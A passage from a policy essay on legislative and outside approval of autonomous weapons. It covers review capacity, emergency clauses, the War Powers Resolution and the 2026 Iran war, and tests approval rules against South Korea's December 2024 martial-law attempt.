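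The pace in Ukraine is higher. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones each month, though many only observe. If 100,000 a month made attack runs, there would be about 3,300 runs a day, as in the third row. If 300,000 did, the fourth row would apply.

A country at war might be able to staff even 625 reviewers. A strike by one small drone that a pilot steers by video already takes three to six people, according to CSIS. Time is the harder constraint. A truck at 40 kilometers an hour travels nearly seven kilometers during a ten-minute review. If three institutions each took ten minutes, one after another, the reviews would last 30 minutes, while a small attack drone may have only about 20 minutes of battery.

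The reviewers' work would also be dull and difficult. At ten minutes per target, one person judges 48 in an eight-hour shift. If one proposed target in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer sees a wrong one about every second day, after approving nearly a hundred others. People who approve almost everything tend to stop checking carefully, and these reviewers would be working while the army waited for a decision.

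Planned targets are easier to review. An air force picks many of its first-day targets weeks ahead, and three institutions could each spend an hour on a thousand of them, a total of 3,000 hours. They would then know the war plan, and the executive would complain about leaks, with some justification. A small campaign is easier still. For 100 strikes a year, as in Somalia, three institutions could each spend ten hours on every strike with the equivalent of about two full-time staff in total.

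### Twenty seconds per target

Reports from Gaza suggest that when the number of targets grows faster than the number of reviewers, each target gets less scrutiny. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published Yuval Abraham's investigation of an AI system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a sample check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the sources said reviewers usually used this time to confirm that the person was male.

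The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the conditions in international law and Israeli directives.

Six people who took part gave broadly consistent accounts, which is fairly strong evidence that reviews were sometimes very short. Their testimony cannot show how common such short reviews were across the whole war. The military's reply describes what analysts were supposed to do. The testimony and the reply could both be true, because soldiers under pressure often skip required steps.

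One person can review 1,000 targets in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but needs nearly 170 hours at ten minutes each, so short reviews are tempting. A commander can meet any demand for speed by shortening each review, without breaking the rule that a human must approve. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed, and checking whether they were men would not identify many of them.

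A law that requires approval of each use should therefore set a minimum for what the reviewer examines, and require the system to record how long each review takes and how often reviewers refuse. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what members should ask defense officials about AI targeting and protection for civilians, and a question about the median length of a review would be a good addition. The HALO Act's records of target selection and operator actions might supply that figure. Auditors could also add known false targets to the queue, as airport security does with images of weapons, and count how many the reviewers approve. The test would have to run on a part of the system that cannot fire.

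### The choices that come before the last one

Some critics think final approval would come too late even if there were plenty of time to decide. *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, argues that software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets by then, so the human gets a narrow set of options that the machine has shaped.

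Someone who approves each strike can stop a bad one, but the software that proposes targets still largely determines where strikes happen. Suppose the software tracks 10,000 vehicles and proposes 40 as enemy transports. The approver reviews the 40 and refuses three. He doesn't know how the software chose the 40, whether it ignored 200 better targets, or whether it moved the only available drones to a district where every target is beside an apartment block.

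Annett and Giordano admit that asking for human approval at every earlier step would take away the speed that makes the software attractive. They would instead write the commander's intentions into the software as constraints and weights. The weights would keep lasting elements such as the mission and the rules of engagement steady, while letting the system adapt quickly to local changes within set bounds.

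This would probably give a commander better control of a fast system, though the article reports no trial of it. It would also matter much more who sets the weights. If one office sets them, that office directs every strike without having to approve any, and a usurper would only need to capture that office. The article proposes no approver outside the military.

The argument also goes a little too far. A person looking at the picture can still see children in the street, which commanders may not have anticipated when setting the weights, and an operator who refuses can stop a massacre. The final check can still catch errors that are visible in an individual case, but it does little about a skewed choice of cases, which nobody can see by looking at them one at a time.

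Outside institutions can examine that choice earlier and with more time. Before activation, they could approve the kinds of target the software may propose, the evidence it needs for each, the number of civilian deaths it may treat as acceptable, and who may change these settings. Auditors could then test the software on cases of their own. For a system that lists security threats inside the country, they could feed in pairs of files identical except for the person's political party and see whether the ranking changes. A judge who saw only the finished list, with a damning file attached to every name, could not tell that the software had only looked at members of the opposition.

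## Writing the emergency clause

Some attacks arrive before any approver can answer, so every approval rule needs an exception for them. But using the exception is faster than getting approval, which gives officials a reason to call more and more situations emergencies. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies."

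The head of government is the obvious person to declare the emergency because he commands the response, but he is also the one the approval rule is meant to check. A drafter can require an outside signer as well, as long as the most urgent decisions do not wait for that signature.

The clause must then limit what the emergency permits. An attack may justify activating weapons that the legislature has already approved for the region. It rarely justifies buying a new type of weapon, because no factory could deliver one in time.

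The length of the emergency period should depend on how soon the ratifying body can meet, not on how long the war may last. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so a week is more than enough time.

An outside institution has to ratify the emergency or end it. Under American surveillance law, for example, the attorney general can begin an emergency wiretap on a suspected foreign agent, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for a court order within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it heard. Congress set the limit at 24 hours in 1978 and extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Nobody can undo a strike, so an emergency clause for weapons needs a different consequence if approval is refused, such as locking the weapons and cutting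 off their funding.

Finally, the clause should end the emergency automatically unless the legislature votes to continue it. Otherwise a usurper only has to stop the legislature from voting, as South Korea's president tried to do with soldiers in December 2024.

### The 60-day clock

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending American forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must end the operation within 60 days of that report, or of its due date if he is late, unless Congress has authorized the fighting. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely.

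The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end the fighting after 60 days if Congress has not authorized it. In practice, the fighting stops at that point only if the president complies, and presidents of both parties have argued that the limit did not apply to them.

The 2011 dispute over Libya matters most for AI weapons. President Obama reported the air campaign to Congress on 21 March, so the 60 days ran out on 20 May, but American forces kept flying until the NATO operation ended in October. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee in June that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities" because the mission, the risk to American troops, the chance of escalation and the force used were all limited. The Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had reportedly disagreed, but Obama sided with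 Koh.

The Trump administration went further in 2025, when its strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific passed the 60-day mark. An official told the Washington Examiner that the strikes did not count as hostilities because they were "conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles" and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger Americans.

If that argument is right, a president could fight for years with drones alone without starting the resolution's clock. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, describes another argument, that forces already in an area were never "introduced" into hostilities there. That argument could cover a squadron of drones stored in a container there. An emergency clause for AI weapons should therefore start its clock when a weapon uses force, regardless of who is at risk or where the weapon was before.

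In the Iran war, Trump tried a different way around the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline. The fighting began on 28 February 2026 and he reported it on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. On that day he wrote to Congress that a ceasefire on 7 April had "terminated" the hostilities. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that American ships had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April and had fired on an Iranian vessel on 19 April. The resolution also covers situations where hostilities are imminent, and Trump was threatening to resume them.

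Earlier presidents had used a milder version of the argument. President Biden treated separate rounds of air strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria as separate operations, each with its own 60-day limit. The lawyer Brian Finucane has called this "salami slicing".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 May | First 60 days run out, and Trump writes that hostilities have terminated |
| 23 June | Both houses have now passed a concurrent resolution to end the war |
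| 7 July | American strikes on Iran resume |
| 10 July | Trump sends a new report, which opens a second 60-day window |
| Early September | The second window closes |
| 24 September | The Senate rejects another resolution, 49 to 50 |
| 19 November | The Senate rejects another, 48 to 51 |

The House had passed the June resolution by 215 to 208 and the Senate by 50 to 48. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president, so it has little or no legal force under *INS v. Chadha*. The next day the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have gone to him, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026) cites a New York Times count of 21 votes on the war by mid-November. In September the advocacy group NIAC Action asked the courts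 to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, 2026).

Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn't actually constrain presidents* (2026) calls the 60-day deadline a "toothless milestone". Anderson disagrees in part, because he thinks presidents reshape their operations to look compliant, since they fear a lawsuit and need money from Congress. Senator Susan Collins changed her vote on Iran explicitly because the 60 days had passed, which supports his view. But the main bombing campaign lasted 38 days, so it ended before the limit could apply. A 60-day limit is far too long for weapons that can hit a thousand targets in a day.

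An activation lock would remove the president's discretion over the deadline. Even if a lawyer argued that hostilities had paused or never begun, the weapons would still stop working on schedule.

### Emergencies that last for decades

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because some earlier emergencies had never been ended. Little writes for History.com that a Senate committee discovered in 1973 that four were still in force, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four and wrote rules for new ones.

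The president alone can declare an emergency under the act, and doing so opens up more than a hundred powers in other statutes. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and he can renew it indefinitely. Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, but after *Chadha* it switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The yearly expiry has done little to end emergencies. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists its latest renewal in November 2025, 46 years later. President Bush's emergency of 14 September 2001 was still in force when Biden renewed it in 2024. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported 30 in effect at once. Many are the legal basis for sanctions that few people oppose, so the count exaggerates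 the danger, but nobody has to defend them in a vote.

Presidents have also used the act to get around a refusal by Congress. In February 2019 Congress gave Trump much less than he wanted for a border wall, so he declared an emergency to take military construction money. Both houses voted to end the emergency. He vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. By June 2025 he was declaring emergencies faster than any earlier president, according to *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president* (Lonsdorf, 2025).

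A drafter should never tie an exception for armed AI to the words "during a national emergency". The United States has had at least one national emergency in force continuously since 1979, so the exception would apply every day.

### Slotkin's one-year waiver

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, or to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It would also forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". For other uses of AI in those weapons, the department would have to follow Directive 3000.09.

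The defense secretary could waive only the rules on autonomous weapons, for up to a year at a time, and the bill sets no limit on renewals. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system erred no more often than trained human operators doing the same job. Congress would receive notice within five days of a waiver for development or fielding, and within five days of any major change to the system, but it would have no vote. The one-page *AI Guardrails Act* summary from Senator Slotkin's office describes the three prohibitions but does not mention the waiver.

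Parts of this are well drafted. The secretary cannot delegate the decision, so one named person is responsible. He cannot waive the nuclear and surveillance bans, even in an emergency. The five-day reporting deadline is also better than the 30 days current law allows for reporting a waiver of Directive 3000.09, but Congress would still learn of most emergencies after the fact, as it would under the 48-hour notice in Gillibrand's bill.

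The error test is a good safeguard against accidents, but it works badly in an emergency. The department would need realistic trials to compare a weapon with human operators, and those take months. During a surprise attack, a secretary could not honestly sign the certificate unless the trials were already done. Because a secretary could easily sign it for a finished program when there was no attack, the waiver would serve mainly as a second route to ordinary fielding.

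The test also does nothing about unlawful orders. The bill counts a result as an error if it is "inconsistent with commander intent", so a robot that shoots exactly the protesters its commander chose has made no error by that definition.

Representative Tom Barrett's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defense bill in June, is looser still. It restricts only "offensive" lethal force. The secretary could waive the restriction for any length of time by finding an imminent threat to national security, and Congress would again get notice within five days.

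### Majorities that have to grow

South Africa's constitution, written after the apartheid government had ruled for years under states of emergency, makes it harder to extend a state of emergency more than once. Under section 37, a state of emergency is lawful only if war, insurrection, disaster or something similar threatens the life of the nation and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. It lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension, of up to three months, needs a majority of the Assembly's members, which is 201 of 400. Every later extension needs 60 percent, or 240 votes, after a public debate. Courts can rule on whether the declaration and anything done under it are valid.

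No government has declared an emergency under section 37 since the constitution took effect in 1997. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute that lets a minister extend it month by month without a vote. It lasted more than two years. The governing party then held 230 seats, ten short of what a second extension under section 37 would have required. The government had a respectable reason for this choice, because a state of disaster does not suspend constitutional rights. But soldiers enforced the lockdown, and in July 2021 the president sent up to 25,000 of them to stop riots, again without section 37. An escalating majority for armed AI has to apply under every emergency power, because otherwise a government can avoid it by invoking a power that doesn't require one.

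Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a steeper version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week, or two if Congress was not in session. A simple majority of Congress could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent, so after about half a year 21 senators could end the emergency.

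David Cole objected that Ackerman trusted politicians too much and courts too little. The response to September 11 gives him some support, since the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. No escalator would have stopped Congress in the first months after the attacks. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to putting a separate emergency regime beside the ordinary Constitution. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have argued more generally that public opinion and elections restrain presidents, and that statutes like the War Powers Resolution do not. Ackerman answered that judges tend to defer during a panic and that their rulings remain as precedents, whereas a temporary regime ends.

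Another objection is that the escalator could end an emergency while the danger is still real. This is a serious problem if the emergency covers everything a state might do to defend itself, but much less serious for a rule about autonomous weapons, because a state that loses the vote keeps its soldiers, aircraft and human-controlled missiles.

An American statute could not fully entrench such majorities, because a later Congress could repeal the 60 percent rule by an ordinary law with the president's signature. Anyone who wanted to avoid the rule would still have to repeal it openly, and a drafter can make the requirement firmer by raising the number of outside signatures needed to unlock a weapon.

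| Rule | Who starts it | First period | Who must ratify | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War Powers Resolution | President | 60 days, or 90 during a withdrawal | Congress | Must end, but presidents dispute when the limit applies |
| National Emergencies Act | President | One year | Nobody | Ends, but the president can renew it alone |
| Slotkin's bill | Defense secretary | Up to one year | Nobody | Ends, but the secretary can renew it alone |
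| Barrett's amendment | Defense secretary | No maximum | Nobody | Continues for as long as the secretary chose |
| South Africa, section 37 | President | 21 days | Majority of the Assembly, then 60 percent | Ends |
| Ackerman's proposal | President | One or two weeks | Majority of Congress, rising to 80 percent | Ends |

### One attack, hour by hour

In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. If an enemy fired the same mix at an American base abroad from 1,000 kilometers away, at two o'clock on a Sunday morning in Washington, the ballistic missiles would arrive in about 12 minutes. The cruise missiles would take over an hour, and drones flying at 185 kilometers an hour would take more than five hours.

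The table shows what each approval point would do if the law had no emergency clause.

| Time after launch | What the defenders want to do | Purchase | Fielding | Activation | Each use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 12 minutes | Intercept ballistic missiles | No delay | No delay | Stops the defense | Stops the defense |
| Up to 6 hours | Intercept cruise missiles and drones | No delay | No delay | Perhaps an hour's delay | Delay for every target |
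| 6 to 24 hours | Hit launch sites with drones already in the region | No delay | No delay | Perhaps an hour's delay | Workable for fixed sites, too slow for moving launchers |
| Days 2 and 3 | Bring in another drone squadron | No delay | Waits for a vote | As above | As above |
| Week 2 onward | Replace the weapons used | Waits for approval | Already settled if the types are the same | As above | As above |

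A purchase veto does not slow the defense in the first days, since the defenders fight with what they already have. It can cause delays once stocks run low. The legislature can prevent this by approving more systems in advance, for example enough to replace wartime losses of types it has already accepted.

If a base already has a mandate for its weapons, a fielding veto affects only reinforcements. Loading a squadron and flying it to the Middle East takes most of a day at best, and the army can do this while Congress debates, provided the weapons stay locked until the vote. The three days Congress took to authorize force in 2001 would therefore have done little harm.

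Institutions could not approve each use against more than 120 ballistic missiles in 12 minutes, which is more than one every six seconds on average. They could do so for the 170 drones, but it would be pointless because the reviews would only confirm that the drones were incoming. At ten minutes per review, three institutions would need 85 hours of work, or 17 reviewers working without a break for five hours.

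Activation is the difficult stage for an emergency clause because an hour's delay would be fatal for missile defense but tolerable for most counterattacks. The rule covers only autonomous weapons, so during that hour commanders could still use crewed aircraft and missiles whose targets a person has set. They would lose only what the locked weapons could add. That loss is fairly small for the American armed forces today, but a military that had replaced most of its human-controlled weapons would have little to use while it waited.

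### Approving interceptors in advance

Most of the conflict disappears if the legislature grants standing permission in peacetime to use interceptors, the weapons that destroy incoming missiles and drones. A sea-skimming missile that flies 250 meters a second and appears 30 kilometers away leaves a ship's crew two minutes. An institution outside the ship can't help in that time, but it can decide months earlier what the ship's defenses may shoot at.

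The Iran war is a further reason to define the permission by target and avoid the word "defensive". Trump's report to Congress described the strikes of 7 July 2026 on Iran, which followed Iranian attacks on commercial ships, as "defensive" and "limited". His administration also called its naval operation in the Strait of Hormuz, with 15,000 service members, a defensive mission. Both descriptions may have been fair, but a permission that covered both actions would cover much of a war. Under Barrett's amendment, an official who called a strike defensive would not even need a waiver.

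A workable permission covers uncrewed objects in flight that are heading for a defended place. It excludes crewed aircraft, people, vehicles and anything on the ground. Some interceptors can also hit these excluded targets or others, such as boats. The rapid-firing guns that protect warships from missiles can hit small boats, and a drone that rams other drones could ram a person. The lock should therefore treat each kind of target as a separate mode, so that the gun can always fire at missiles but needs a fresh permission to fire at boats.

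A standing permission of this kind would be of very little use to a usurper, because he can't use machines that hit only flying, uncrewed objects to arrest a legislature. He could still use them to shoot down the drones that journalists fly to film arrests made by other forces.

### The clause

Once interceptors have their own permission, the remaining emergencies leave at least an hour or so, enough time to telephone someone. The emergency declaration can therefore still require outside signatures, but fewer of them. Suppose the law names five outside signers, with the same assumed odds as the key-holders of an activation lock (95 percent reachable, 10 percent compromised). If one signature is enough, at least one signer will almost certainly be reachable, but a usurper has a 41 percent chance of controlling at least one. If two are required, enough signers are still reachable more than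 99.99 percent of the time, and the usurper's chance of controlling enough of them falls to about 8 percent. Requiring four is much safer, and the small risk of not reaching enough signers is acceptable once the initial shock is over.

> If an armed attack has begun or is about to begin, the president and two outside signers may activate approved autonomous weapons against the attacker's armed forces for up to 72 hours. Four outside signers may extend this once, to the end of the tenth day. Any later use requires a law that names the attacker, the weapons and an end date. Weapons must lock when their permission ends. Without such a law, emergency use against one opponent may not exceed ten days in any 180. This section permits no new type of weapon, no increase in approved numbers and no use within the country.

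The 180-day limit stops an executive from declaring a new emergency each time the old one runs out. If a second real attack came within that period, the executive could still use the interceptors and every human-controlled weapon, and Congress would have had ten days' warning that it might need to vote.

The ban on domestic use will draw the most objections, since enemies can attack at home too. But police and soldiers can respond there, and a false emergency in the capital is far more dangerous to a democracy than one abroad. The standing permission for interceptors would still apply over American cities.

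An attack on the legislature is harder to plan for. In 2005 the House adopted a rule that lets the members who can attend form a quorum after a catastrophe, but Congress might still be unable to meet for weeks. The statute could let four signers renew the permission every ten days until both houses can meet, as long as the signers, not the president, certify that the houses cannot. Governors suit this role because they are spread across the country.

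Every permission carries signatures and an end date, so auditors can count them and publish the totals each quarter without revealing operations. The clearest warning sign is a year with more emergency activations than ordinary ones. One bad month at the start of a war can cause this without any abuse, so the law should not treat it as proof of abuse. The law could instead suspend the emergency power until the legislature votes to restore it, a vote an honest executive should be able to win.

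Other signs appear earlier. Officials may stop filing ordinary requests because the emergency route is easier. New declarations may follow within days of old ones lapsing, notices may keep arriving on the last permitted day, and renewals may repeat the same sentence each year. CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces the 2024 renewal of the September 11 emergency, which still refers to "the continuing and immediate threat of further attacks" 23 years after the first declaration.

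A falling number of emergencies can also be misleading, because officials may now be counting the same strikes under the standing permission for self-defense. Auditors should therefore check what the interceptors hit.

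## Testing the approval against an attempt to seize power

The hardest test for an approval rule is a leader who already commands the army, chose the defense minister and can declare the emergency himself. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol was in that position on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent soldiers to keep the National Assembly from meeting. The soldiers carried weapons that the state had bought lawfully. The attempt collapsed within about six hours. Court rulings and testimony now document the night well enough to check which approvals could have stopped him.

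### Six hours in Seoul

The opposition held a majority in the Assembly and had blocked much of Yoon's program. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, after the cabinet has deliberated. The president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members (at least 151) demands it, and cannot veto the demand.

Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before he went on television. Several of them, including the prime minister, testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). He called nine other members too late or not at all. The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2024) covers most of what followed.

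| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 10:30 p.m. | Yoon announces martial law |
| By about 11:00 p.m. | Police begin to keep politicians and journalists out of the Assembly |
| 11:25 p.m. | The army chief becomes martial law commander, and a decree soon bans all political activity |
| 11:48 p.m. | Soldiers arriving by truck and helicopter try to force their way into the Assembly |
| 12:24 a.m. | Soldiers smash a window and enter the main building |
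| 1:02 a.m. | 190 members vote unanimously to end martial law |
| Next hour | Soldiers start to leave |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon lifts martial law |

Prosecutors later put the forces involved at about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police. According to the Constitutional Court's findings, in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Yoon told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the door and pull out the people inside, because too few members had arrived to hold a valid vote. The court also found that he telephoned the national police chief six times, and that the chief ordered a complete blockade. The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had another commander trace the Assembly's speaker and party leaders for possible arrest. Soldiers also went to the National Election Commission, where Yoon wanted them to inspect the computers.

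Many people who received these orders stalled. Colonel Kim Moon-sang controlled permission for helicopters to enter Seoul's airspace. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* says he refused three times because the crews would not say clearly why they were coming, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes a shorter hold, from 10:59 to 11:11 p.m. Another officer told his troops to stop short of the bridge to the island where the Assembly sits. Military lawyers objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out. He did not carry out the order.

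According to an opposition lawmaker's account in The Korea Times (2024), some soldiers at the election commission went to a convenience store and ate instant noodles until the Assembly had voted. The lawmaker also alleged that a superior beat a major who questioned the order and forced him onto the bus. The stalling only partly succeeded. The Constitutional Court found that troops took duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system, though nobody removed the servers.

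Aides inside the Assembly piled furniture against the doors, and some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in. The vote had 39 more members than it needed, and by then soldiers had been in the main building for 38 minutes. If the helicopters had not waited, and everything after their arrival had happened that much earlier, the soldiers would have had 50 minutes inside before the vote by Kyunghyang Shinmun's figure for the wait, or 78 by I-CONnect's.

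The danger continued after the vote. The army chief testified that Yoon went to the martial law command post a little after 1 a.m. (The Korea Times, 2024). In Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other*, a lieutenant colonel recalls an order at around 2 a.m. to check how many more troops were available. The army chief denied seeking reinforcements after the vote. For more than three hours after the Assembly's demand became binding, whether it took effect depended on Yoon and any further soldiers he might have sent.

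### What the courts did later

The Assembly failed to impeach Yoon on 7 December, when nearly all his party's members boycotted the vote. It succeeded a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, 111 days after it received the case. The court credited the Assembly's quick vote against martial law to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

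The criminal cases took longer. In February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed. The same court sentenced the former defense minister to 30 years and the former national police chief to 12. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for offenses that included infringing the cabinet members' right to deliberate and using presidential guards to resist arrest.

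According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the judges in the insurrection case held that an unlawful declaration of martial law is not in itself insurrection, because treating it as insurrection could deter a president from commanding the army in a real crisis. They found insurrection because troops were sent to stop the Assembly from working. They also acquitted a retired colonel and a police official for lack of evidence that the two had known of and shared the purpose of overthrowing the constitutional order, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains. An approval law can set a clearer line by making it a crime to switch on an armed machine without the required signatures. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the officer knew the signatures were missing.

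In July 2025 the Assembly also amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from its grounds without the speaker's permission. That is a kind of fielding approval by someone outside the president's chain of command.

### Which approvals Yoon would still have needed

Purchase approval could not have helped, because Yoon bought nothing for the operation. It would have applied only years earlier, when the equipment was bought, and the same would be true if a usurper inherited a fleet of armed robots.

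The effect of requiring approval for fielding would have depended on the law's wording. Some of the units were permanently based in or near Seoul, so a law that approved fielding by region alone would already have covered them. If the law had instead approved a specific mission, such as defending the capital against North Korea, sending the units to the Assembly would have been a new fielding and therefore illegal. But the operation was already illegal in several ways. Yoon had not held a proper cabinet deliberation and did not promptly notify the Assembly, and neither violation stopped the helicopters. A court order could have stopped an illegal fielding only if a judge had issued it within two and a half hours and soldiers had obeyed it.

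Each-use approval would also not yet have been given, but the requirement might never have applied. Nobody died, and the soldiers did not open fire. The plan was to block doors and remove people, which soldiers can do without firing. A law that counted only weapons fire as force would have covered almost nothing that happened at the Assembly. To guard against a seizure of power, the law should count blocking an entrance or holding a person as a use of force.

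Only activation approval could have worked during the night. On 3 December the Assembly had to get 151 members past a police blockade before soldiers reached the chamber. If machines had formed the blockade, and each had needed several outside signatures to enter a mode in which it could restrain people, Yoon would have had to get those signatures first. If the signers had been asleep, the machines would have stayed locked.

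An activation lock would not have affected the 1,600 human soldiers, however, because it only replaces the check that automation removes.

### The same night with machines

Suppose that an attempt to seize power succeeds only if ten people all obey, and that each has an 80 percent chance of obeying without delay, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If automation leaves only two such people, the chance rises to 64 percent. These numbers are invented, and refusals are not independent, since one officer's hesitation encourages others. But that also makes a human force a stronger check than an automated one, because hesitation has more people to spread to.

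Most of the delays in Seoul came from people in the middle of the chain of command. Software could route a drone through the city's airspace without a colonel asking why it was coming, and a ground robot would not stop at a convenience store, as some soldiers did. Soldiers facing aides and protesters were reluctant to hurt them, and the judges noted as a mitigating factor that the plotters had tried to limit live ammunition and direct physical force. Whether machines would be similarly limited in using force would depend on whoever set their rules.

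Automation could also help the defenders if developers had built the machines to refuse such orders and no one acting alone could remove that rule. Machines would still need mechanics and software staff, who might stall as the soldiers did. One night is also weak evidence of how soldiers generally behave. The trial judges did not consider Yoon's plan highly sophisticated, so a better-prepared president might have succeeded with human troops.

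### Six ways around an approval

Someone trying to seize power, with lawyers and time, would rather comply with a lax reading of the law than break it openly, because subordinates obey more readily when an order looks legal. The table gives rough judgments of how well each approval point would hold up against the most likely ways of seizing power.

| Way around | Purchase | Fielding | Activation | Each use |
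| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabel the system | Weak if the agency labels its own purchases | Weak for the same reason | Better, since a lock already installed still works | Weak if the agency can say a person chose the target |
| Move it to a domestic role | No help | Good if the approval names a mission | Good if the permission names an area | Good, but late |
| Use an agency the law omits | No help | No help | Helps only if the weapon keeps its lock | No help |
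| Appoint loyal approvers | Good, since voters choose the legislature | Good for the same reason | Depends on who appoints the signers | Poor if reviewers are ordinary officials |
| Delegate the decision | Good while the legislature controls the money | Poor if the law names only one office | Good if the weapon checks signatures | Poor, since the decision moves down the chain |
| Claim an emergency | Good, since few emergencies turn on a purchase | Fair | Poor if the president alone can waive it | Poor for the same reason |

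### The munition and the software that commands it

An official who wants to avoid a public fight would do best to say that a system is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS points out that the definition in Directive 3000.09 depends on whether an operator still has to intervene, not on what the system is made of. Yet CSIS says officials still apply the label to the drone or munition and overlook the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike.

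Suppose an agency owns 500 simple drones, each of which can only fly to coordinates it receives. A separate program watches a city, picks 500 people and sends their positions to the drones. An inspector who examined the drones one at a time would find no autonomous weapon among them, and the agency could truthfully say so, even though no person chose any of the targets.

CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. CSIS does not oppose the technology, and wants the change mainly so that the United States can build and field such software faster and better. The drawback is that the definition would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and a lawyer could argue that this includes a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A legislature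 that had to approve all of these would soon approve them in bulk.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors clarifying the existing categories. Its examples show a second form of relabeling, in which only the policy for using the machine changes. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous because of how the military uses it. A commander could make it autonomous by dropping the requirement for an operator's decision, without a purchase or a visible change to the drone.

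The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks have scattered by the time a swarm of drones arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for each tank on their own, a problem raised in Just Security. The same vagueness would be more dangerous at home. A government lawyer could call the crowd outside a parliament a specific group, and one operator's selection would then cover everyone in it.

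> A combination of machines and software is an autonomous weapon system if any mode already in its software lets it use force against a target that no person individually selected. A disputed system counts as one until a court rules otherwise.

The second sentence matters as much as the first, because without it the agency's own label would remain in force through years of litigation. The word "individually" would cover some existing weapons that few people worry about, such as certain torpedoes and missile defenses, so the legislature would have to exempt those by name.

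### Approved for the border, sent to the parliament

The special forces sent to the Assembly existed to fight North Korea, so no one had to create a unit for the job. Someone trying to seize power with robots could likewise use machines fielded for another purpose. Colonel Kim asked the helicopter crews what their mission was. An approval that names the mission makes asking that question a legal duty for everyone who handles the machines.

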